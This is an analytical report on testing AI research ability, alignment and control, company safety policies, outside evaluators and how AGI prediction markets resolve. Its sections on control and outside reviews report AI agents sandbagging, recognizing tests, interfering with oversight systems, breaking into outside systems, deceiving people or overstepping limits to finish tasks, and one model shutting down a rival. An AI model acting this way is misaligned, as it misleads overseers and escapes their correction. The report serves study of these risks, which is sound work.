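Other differences count against testing. An AI might recognize an experiment and behave harmlessly until it ends, which a virus can't do. A laboratory also has no commercial reason to release a dangerous virus, but a company that learned its AI had passed a full test would be under great pressure to use it, because the AI would be worth a great deal of money.

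### A rule for deciding

Suppose for simplicity that a full test is dangerous only if the AI really has the ability. Whether to run it then depends on six quantities:

- p is the probability, before the test, that the AI has the ability.
- s is the probability that the test detects the ability if it is there.
- f is the probability of a false alarm if it isn't.
- B is the harm that people avert by acting on a correct positive result.
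- H is the harm that the test adds if the ability is there.
- C is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

The test is worth running if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

p × s × B > p × H + (1 − p) × f × C

Dividing both sides by p gives

s × B > H + f × C × (1 − p) / p

If the test gave no false alarms, p would not affect whether its expected benefit outweighs its expected danger, because a low p reduces both by the same proportion. A test is therefore not safe enough to run just because the AI probably lacks the ability. With false alarms, a low p makes the test less worthwhile, because a larger share of the positive results will be wrong.

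Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting on a correct warning lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and that the test adds 1 point if the AI has the ability. The test detects the ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A needless pause is as bad as adding half a point of risk. The left side of the rule is then 0.8 × 4, or 3.2.

| Probability that the AI has the ability | Left side | Right side | Run the test? |
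|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 2.2% | 3.2 | 3.2 | Break-even |
| 1% | 3.2 | 5.95 | No |

The simplifying assumption is wrong because agents can attack outsiders during a test whether or not they are good at AI research, as the 2026 incidents showed. If the test adds harm h in either case, h/p must be added to the right side. Even an h of 0.05 points doubles the break-even probability from 2.2% to 4.4%.

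Sandbagging could matter more. If an AI with the ability hid it often enough to push s below 25%, the left side would fall below 1, and the test would do more harm than good at any value of p.

Even a test that satisfies the rule is the wrong choice if a safer one would do better. Suppose a restricted test had the same false alarm rate as the full test and detected the ability only 60% of the time, but added 0.05 points of risk. At p = 10%, the left side of the rule would exceed the right side by 1.9 for the restricted test, compared with 1.75 for the full test.

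The calculation also depends on whether anyone would act on the test's result. If a company or government had only a one-in-four chance of responding to a correct warning, the left side would fall from 3.2 to 0.8, and the test would no longer be worth running. This supports a narrower version of Colbourn's conclusion. A prediction market uses the answer only to pay the winners, so a full test run just to settle a question would carry all of the risk and avert almost no harm. A government that had committed in advance to halt development after a positive result would have a much better reason to run the same test.

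## What superalignment and control would have to show first

Colbourn allowed a full test only if people had solved superalignment or control. Not everyone would recognize a solution to either problem on sight, so this condition gives little guidance until someone specifies what would count as one.

Superalignment concerns what an AI aims at, and control concerns whether it could do serious harm if its aims were bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI in a full test has bad aims and, if it does, a 5% chance that it defeats the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. The risk of such a catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Better alignment would lower the 10% and better control would lower the 5%, so enough success with either could make the test acceptable. How much success is enough depends on what people would do with the test result.

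### What would count as a solution

In the weakest sense, solving superalignment means being confident that a particular AI will do what people intend during a particular trial. This isn't enough for a full test, because the trial may produce a better AI or the knowledge of how to build one. An AI could behave perfectly for three months and still design a successor whose aims nobody had checked. People would need a method that also works on the successor and on whatever the successor builds.

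Good behavior is also weak evidence of good aims, since an AI with bad aims might behave well until it had a better opportunity. Even without deception, ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If an AI misbehaves in none of n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 runs without misbehavior.

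The runs also have to resemble the situation people care about. Anthropic's own tests did not predict well how Mythos 5 would behave in UK AISI's exercise, and a full test would be another new set-up.

Control is easier to check in one respect, because evaluators don't have to find out what the AI wants. They can assume the worst about its aims and ask whether the safeguards would still prevent serious harm. But the answer holds only up to a certain level of ability, so safeguards that work on this year's models may fail on next year's. For a full test of research ability, the safeguards would have to work on an AI that matches the best researchers at a leading company, without restricting it so much that the test no longer measured what it could do.

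### OpenAI's superalignment team

The word "superalignment" comes from OpenAI, which announced a team of that name in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI said it had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI. Its existing methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and people can't reliably supervise an AI much smarter than they are. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, The Decoder reported.

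AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the OpenAI team's plan to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI would run this automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power and align more capable systems step by step. To test its methods, the team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether it could detect the misalignment.

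In the team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, a weak AI stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but worse than when it was trained on correct answers. This was encouraging because it suggested that a weak supervisor's mistakes need not limit a strong model to the supervisor's level. But the approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and the experiment didn't address models that hide their aims.

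OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had come to prioritize products over safety. Even if OpenAI had delivered everything it pledged, that amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as its supply grew, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by 2023. If the supply tripled every year, the pledged amount would be less than 1% of it after three years.

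The idea of using AI to help solve alignment has outlasted the superalignment team. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will lead to a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the process itself. The team's four-year deadline for solving alignment would have fallen in July 2027. If both projects had kept to schedule, OpenAI would have had eight months between solving alignment and reaching its March 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher.

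### The circularity problem

Colbourn would test an AI's research ability only after someone had solved alignment, but OpenAI's plan was to solve alignment with an AI that had much of this ability. Alignment research is mostly machine-learning research. It includes designing training methods, running experiments on large models and interpreting the results. If an AI can do this as well as a person, it can probably also do much of the work of making AI more capable. The plan could never start if people refused to build or test such an AI until they had solved alignment, but if they went ahead, they would be relying on an AI to help decide whether AIs like it were trustworthy.

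Critics saw the plan as an excuse to keep developing AI, since OpenAI could argue that it needed very capable AI to protect people from very capable AI. That may be unfair to the researchers, but the company had a commercial interest in believing the argument.

Anthropic already faces a version of this problem. Its models increasingly do research, including safety research, and the company warned in an October filing for its stock offering that misaligned behavior could undermine that work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The filing also disclosed that models, including Anthropic's own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate, grade or oversee them, and that some AIs used to assess other models had misbehaved too.

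One approach is to align an AI that people can still check, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and repeat. People then never have to trust an AI far beyond what they have verified. But errors could accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving the right aims, ten steps have only about a 60% chance, and even at 99% per step the chance is about 90%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody repairs them later, which is probably too pessimistic if the AIs get better at finding mistakes.

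The steps might also come too quickly for anyone to check. METR published its review of the automated-research risks from Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they would have improved in that time by as much as they used to in about seven months.

Leike has argued that judging research is easier than doing it, so people could supervise an AI whose work they couldn't have produced themselves. Checking a mathematical proof or a faster program is easier than producing one. It is less clear that the same holds for alignment research, where a wrong conclusion might look convincing until a dangerous AI acted on it.

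A less ambitious approach is to automate narrower safety work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for more cases in which models had broken into outside systems. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found no new case as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 380 years of full-time work. Claude didn't have to be a great researcher to do this review, and people could check a sample of its verdicts. Tools like this are worth building whether or not anyone runs a full test, but finding bad behavior is much easier than training an AI to have good aims.

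Control may offer the best answer to the circularity. If safeguards could prevent serious harm from an AI about as capable as a person, people could use it for alignment research even if they distrusted it. Preventing that harm is a much smaller problem than aligning an AI far more capable than people. But safeguards against dramatic actions don't guarantee good work. An AI could do slightly worse research than it was capable of across thousands of tasks, and no single result might look suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and assesses it separately from other threats.

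People could also avoid the circle by solving alignment without automated researchers, during a global pause like the one Colbourn wants. Governments would have to maintain the pause until the research was finished, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### When companies' safeguards apply

Companies' safety policies differ in strictness, but they generally put the test before the safeguards. If companies accepted Colbourn's condition, their policies would require the safeguards first.

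| Policy | Main safeguards at the AI research thresholds | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Stronger security and protection against severe harm | Before deployment, including major agents for internal use only |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | During development, once a model has reached the level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stronger security and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | Safety case before release and before large-scale internal use |
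| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stronger security and, at the lower level, a written case on misalignment | Once a model has reached the threshold |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Risk reports and review by the company's leaders | Reports every three to six months, with a review before internal use |

None of these policies requires research-specific safeguards before a company starts training a model or tests it. The company usually learns from a test whether a threshold applies. Testing first works well for knowledge of virology, because an AI can take a virology exam without causing harm. In a full test of AI research, the AI could do the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent before the company knows whether it needs them.

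Companies do take some precautions earlier. Anthropic's report describes monitoring and limits on access during training and evaluations. Anthropic can also act on what it expects from future models, as it did when it announced in November that it had met its threshold. But a company that does this still has to decide what to do next, and Anthropic now has more discretion over that decision than it used to.

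thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the February revision as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. It gives Anthropic's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose the board) the chance to veto big advances in capability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop, even if other companies didn't, when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also complained that a separate compliance framework put no binding limits on internal use. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended both policies as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

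Amodei has a point about flexibility, since Anthropic has had to rewrite its research threshold repeatedly as it learned more. But flexibility is least useful in a rule about whether to run a dangerous test, because the company would most want to relax that rule when it believed it had an extremely valuable AI and rivals were close behind.

### What outside reviewers have found

The broadest outside evidence on control comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes the results, agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't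 have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that the agents were mostly trying to complete their tasks, which is less alarming than a plan to take over. But an agent doing AI research could cause great harm if it cheated on a task such as checking whether the next model was safe.

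Much of the reassurance came from the agents' limitations. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so people could probably monitor them by reading it. But outside reviewers have found gaps in companies' monitoring, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its own doesn't cover every deployment. METR expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings from early 2026 may no longer hold.

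METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, considered the risk low partly because the models' abilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody could have comparable evidence before a full test, because the test would give the AI freedom it had never had.

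ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In one experiment, several Claude agents had to compete in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

The August report relies more on alignment than on control for the worst case, in which a model has severe bad aims that affect its behavior in all kinds of situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic considered this "very unlikely", but if it were true, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It based the "very unlikely" on four reasons:

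- its experience with earlier models
- its experiments with deliberately harmful training
- the way it had trained the current models
- the results of its alignment tests

Taken separately, each reason made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four moderate reasons add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose the odds of severe hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each reason divides them by three. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or about a 1% chance. If they share a flaw, for instance because models behave better when they recognize a test, the four together might be only as strong as two independent ones. The odds would then be 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

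In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither.

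Arguing that an AI is too limited to be dangerous can't justify a full test. People would consider running one only on an AI that might match the best researchers, and such an AI would probably have the strategic judgment that METR found lacking in early 2026. If the AI passed, that would remove the main reason for thinking it was safe.

### Which conditions people have met

| Condition for a full test | Status in December 2026 |
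|---|---|
| The company could find and shut down a large rogue deployment | Met for the models of early 2026, but METR expected this to become less certain within months |
| The models already in use pose a low risk | Probably met for Anthropic's July models, mainly because of their limited ability |
| Safeguards would hold against an AI as capable as the best researchers | Unmet, since nobody appears to have shown that they would |
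| Company policy requires those safeguards before the test | Unmet |
| Outsiders can check the safety case before the company goes ahead | Unmet, since METR's reviews of the July models came out more than three months later |
| The AI has good aims, and so will the AIs it builds | Not yet measurable, because an AI that hides bad aims could pass the same tests as one with good aims |

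## Who decides the outcome, and what they stand to gain

Nobody has met the conditions for a full test, so anyone who settles an AGI question in the next few years will probably have to do it without one. The answer may then depend on who decides, what evidence they can get and whether they would gain from a yes or a no.

| Who decides | Evidence they can see | Who gains from which ruling | How a dispute ends |
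|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff, as on Metaculus | Whatever is public | Forecasters gain or lose points, and usually no money changes hands | Staff rule, or a Resolution Council does for a few questions |
| The question's author and two chosen experts, as on Metaculus' main AGI questions | Whatever is public, plus anything a developer shows them | An expert may work for an AI company or own shares in one | Majority vote |
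| A market's creator, as on Manifold | Whatever is public | The creator may have bet on the outcome | The creator rules, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases |
| A company, by announcing AGI | Everything the company has | The company may attract customers and investors with a yes | The exchange decides whether the statement counts |
| An expert panel under contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2025 | Never made public | OpenAI gained from a yes and Microsoft from a no | The panel's finding, with no announced right of appeal |

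### Rulings by people who also bet

The creator of the Manifold market *In what year will we have AGI?*, a user called dreev, is conscientious about how to resolve it. To define AGI, dreev starts from Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker and leaves out physical skills. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. If a company claims to have AGI, dreev will lean toward disbelieving it.

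The AI must also be able to pass a long, adversarial Turing test. One trader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting what it was. In reply, dreev suggested asking the human participants to play AI versions of themselves, so that they and the AI would give the same answer. This is a neat solution, but another trader was surely right that nobody would ever run such a test.

The market's creator, dreev, also bets in it and says so. dreev promises to explain and discuss the ruling if traders object to it in good faith, and to hand the decision to someone else if necessary. Traders have to rely on that promise, and dreev urges them to ask clarifying questions before they bet.

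A market's creator can also disappear. A user called RemNi opened a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before various years up to 2048, then deleted the account. Manifold's moderators had to work out how to settle them. One moderator, dreev, had bet heavily on "no", as the discussion under *Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows.

The main options were the drop-in remote worker and the long Turing test. Because dreev expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet, choosing it would have favored dreev's own bets. To avoid looking biased, dreev leaned toward the Turing test. But some traders had bet "no" because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test, so that choice could have cost them money. Canceling the markets wouldn't have been neutral either, because it would have taken back profits traders had already made.

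Bringing in experts doesn't necessarily remove the creator's influence. The creator of Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 planned to rule yes only if a system seemed to qualify and a majority of industry experts agreed. The creator expected a system to qualify but bet "no", doubting that the experts would recognize it. Since nobody had listed the experts, the creator would also have to judge what most of them thought. One trader objected to relying on industry experts at all, comparing it to asking car salesmen how good their cars are.

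### A company's word

Real-money exchanges avoid ruling on what AGI is by asking whether a company will announce it. Kalshi has a market that resolves as yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. The rules appear in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. In April 2026, traders gave such an announcement a 15% chance before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030.

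Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has stricter rules about wording. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. Jensen Huang's remark that AGI had arrived therefore wouldn't count unless he meant that NVIDIA had achieved it. Brockman's suggestion about Astra is closer, but he was guessing what people will say later, not stating that OpenAI has AGI.

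Criteria like these are easy to apply, but they measure what a company chooses to announce. A company could announce AGI to impress investors, or build it without announcing it. In late 2025, according to The Information, Manifold's traders saw even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. A few months later, Kalshi's traders saw nearly even odds that OpenAI alone would announce it before 2030. The dates and the traders differ, but part of the gap probably reflects a belief that companies will claim AGI before skeptical judges would accept it.

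Even an announcement can be ambiguous. Polymarket's version accepts official information from OpenAI or one of its representatives, but it also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. If Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had built AGI, newspapers reported this as an announcement, and the company then explained that he had been speaking loosely, the two sources would conflict. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the market as having several sources and no rule for choosing between them.

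On Polymarket, an approved proposer submits the outcome to a system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle. The proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on the answer. These voters can read the news but have no access to OpenAI's models, and some may have bets on the outcome.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

The largest sums that ever depended on a definition of AGI were in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. The published definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is far too vague for a contract.

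The two companies reportedly agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors were entitled to. This test is less clear than it first appears. Because it refers to the ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned, someone might have had to estimate what a system would earn over many years, and the answer would have depended on prices and competitors as well as on the AI.

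Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. This gave it a reason to decide early. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI had planned to declare AGI prematurely when it released an AI coding agent.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft had a lot to lose from a yes:

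- its share of OpenAI's revenue would end
- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end, if it hadn't already ended in 2030
- its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud would end

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. The revenue share was 20% of OpenAI's sales. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from all its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

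A panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI judge itself, but the announcement named neither the members nor the test they would use. The panel would also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could stop a premature claim but couldn't reveal a system that OpenAI chose not to disclose.

The panel never had to rule. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI will keep paying the revenue share through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position said "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) pointed out that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

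Under the amendment, OpenAI no longer saves billions by declaring AGI, so a declaration would be somewhat more credible. But the amendment also removed the only group of experts with a contractual duty to check such a claim. Traders don't seem to have thought the contract mattered much. The odds that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026 were 11% to 15% in late 2025 and still 12% on Polymarket in June.

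### What outsiders can see

Companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months, before anyone else can try them. A system could therefore meet a forecasting question's criteria while the resolver is still examining its weaker predecessor. This matters most for questions about AI research, because a company can benefit from an automated researcher without selling it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026, warned that a company could go through an "intelligence explosion" without the public knowing (*Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, Business Standard, 2026).

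Outside evaluators have gained better access over the past year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its account. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered internal models at four companies, METR could read the models' unedited reasoning, and none of the companies had the right to approve the final report.

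The companies still had a lot of influence over the pilot. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and the public might never have learned that it had taken part. They could redact or anonymize private information, and METR flagged this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This compromise is understandable for a pilot, but a resolver reading the report can't tell what a less dependent reviewer would have added.

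In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticize those redactions in public but can't reveal what they cover.

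Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

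The companies still choose their own evaluators, and few people are qualified to do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the nonprofit had struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes what companies should help outsiders establish:

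- what their internal incidents reveal about alignment, and whether training may be hiding worse problems
- whether their internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the improvement of their models

METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The evidence on speed would help most with a question about AI research. If several companies published that evidence every few months in the same form, a resolver could compare the companies instead of relying on a single audit with most of the best evidence removed, such as METR's report on Anthropic.

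Disclosure laws are of limited help to forecasters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new leading model they release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries bear most directly on unreleased models, but a resolver can't get them through a public records request because they are exempt. The law also doesn't require a company to disclose whether its AI could replace its researchers.

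A resolver in late 2026 can therefore learn more about unreleased models than a year earlier, though the information is often late and incomplete. The embedded evaluators' job is to assess risk, and none has agreed to resolve forecasting questions.

### When winnings may be worth less

Even with an honest resolver and full evidence, a market price can differ from the probability of AGI because traders care what their winnings will be worth. An extra dollar might matter much less than it does today if AGI made everyone rich, and money might be useless if AGI caused a catastrophe.

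Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance and expects money to be worth half as much to them if it arrives. A "yes" share costs q dollars and pays $1. The trader gains 1 − q if AGI arrives, but values this at only half, and loses q at full value if it doesn't. If the trader is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, they break even when

0.30 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.70 × q

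This gives q = 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents. It is slightly more than half of 30 cents because the money the trader would keep by not buying the share would also be worth half as much in a world with AGI. For a probability p and a relative value of money v, the general formula is

price = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives, compared with a dollar if it doesn't | Price when the true probability is 30% |
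|---|---|
| Twice as much | 46 cents |
| The same | 30 cents |
| Half as much | 18 cents |
| A tenth as much | 4 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

If every trader valued money half as much after a yes resolution as after a no, the 12-cent price on Polymarket in June would correspond to a probability of about 21%. That error of about nine percentage points is larger than most distortions from tying up money for years.

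However, it isn't clear that money would be worth less after AGI. Someone who expects AI to take their job might need money more, and could buy "yes" shares as insurance. Investments might also grow much faster, which would make each dollar more useful to anyone willing to wait. Such traders would push the price above the true probability, and the market would reflect traders' different fears and hopes.

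The effect should also be small in announcement markets, because they pay out soon after a company makes a statement, when shops, rents and salaries will probably have changed little. It would matter more in a market that paid only after AI had transformed the economy.

The amounts at stake so far are too small for most traders to worry about the value of money after AGI. By June, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, had counted $78,000 of trading on an OpenAI announcement in 2026, or about $155 for each of 504 traders. It shows $358,000 for the 2025 version. By comparison, people bet $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a single week, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, and nearly $10 million on OpenAI's latest model in one week of late 2025. Metaculus avoids the problem almost entirely because its points can't buy anything.

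### Betting on an event one can cause

A large bet on an event could give someone a reason to bring it about. Anyone holding "yes" shares would profit from running the full test that Colbourn feared if the market required an AI to do unrestricted research, or from a premature announcement if the market required only an announcement.

At present no AI company would announce AGI just to win money on a prediction market. Polymarket's 2026 market had about $9,100 of liquidity in June, a rough measure of how much people could trade without moving the price far. Spending that much on yes shares at 12 cents each would make a profit of about $67,000 if the market resolved yes, though probably less in practice, because such heavy buying would raise the price. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in April. A rise of one thousandth of a percent would be worth about $8.5 million to its shareholders, so the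 company already has far stronger reasons to announce AGI than winnings from any prediction market.

For an employee, though, $67,000 may be a lot of money. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). An analytics firm had found 60 accounts with 77 suspicious positions on events involving OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. An employee probably couldn't order a full test to win a bet, but might be able to influence the wording or timing of an announcement.

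Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should only make prices more accurate, which helps people who only want the information. This is right when the insider knows about something that will happen anyway, but not when the insider can change what happens or help decide how the question resolves, because the price then partly predicts what that person will do for money.

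A bet would tempt people who wrongly believed the test was safe, and they are the ones most likely to run it. This answers another objection, that a bet offers no reward for causing a catastrophe because the winner couldn't enjoy the winnings. The objection does hold for someone who was sure the test would end in disaster, who by the formula above would pay nothing for a "yes" share.

The stakes could also grow. Monthly trading across all prediction markets has already risen from millions of dollars to billions. If an AGI market reached hundreds of millions of dollars, the winnings could matter to a small AI company or a group of employees with access to a strong model.

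Evaluators will face a similar temptation much sooner. METR's staff at Anthropic may know weeks before publication that a model has crossed a threshold, and they could profit from betting on it even in a small market. The problem has already come up in accounting, where a KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on companies the firm audits, according to Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A ban on owning shares wouldn't by itself stop evaluators from betting on what the company's models can do.

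## Writing a question that needs no full test

A question about automated AI research gives nobody a reason to run a full test if safer evidence can resolve it. Some of that evidence would come from easier or more artificial tests, and some is already in companies' records.

### Warning levels

The simplest substitute is to ask about a level of ability that AI will reach before the dangerous one. The warning margin is the gap deliberately left between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. If the ability grows at a steady rate, the margin buys this much time:

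warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / warning level)

Suppose the measured ability doubles every 105 days, which is close to the recent pace of time horizons. A warning level at a quarter of the dangerous level then gives two doublings, or 210 days, of warning. If the doubling time halves, the same warning level gives 105 days. To get back to 210 days, the warning level would have to be a sixteenth of the dangerous level.

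The doubling time has already fallen by nearly this much. METR estimated the long-run doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. Anyone who relied on that trend to set a threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level would have expected two doublings, or 392 days, of warning, which is almost twice what the recent pace allows.

Some of the warning time also passes before evaluators find out that AI has reached the level. A delay like the 113 days before METR published its review of Anthropic's July models would use up more than half of a 210-day warning and all of a 105-day one. Measurement error can matter just as much. The confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon spanned about 2.7 doublings, so the uncertainty about a single model was larger than the whole margin.

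The hardest problem is that nobody knows what level of ability is dangerous. If it is the ability to complete research projects that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, the warning level is a quarter of that, or 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra could already do tasks of roughly that length in November, so models may have already reached the warning level. If the dangerous level is a year-long project of 2,000 hours, the warning level is 500 hours, which models would reach in about a year at the recent pace.

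The warning level should also cover AI that speeds up research without replacing anyone. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument missed this possibility. A warning level that depends on AI replacing staff could therefore be reached too late. Setting a level adds almost no danger by itself, but it helps only if someone has decided in advance what to do when AI reaches it.

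### Rediscovering old science

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said an AI that managed this would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The proposal is attractive for safety because a success would reproduce a theory that has been known for more than a century.

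Nobody appears to have run this test with a model anywhere near as capable as today's best, but several people have tried smaller versions. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarizes reporting by *Nature* on these attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein toward general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physical language without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

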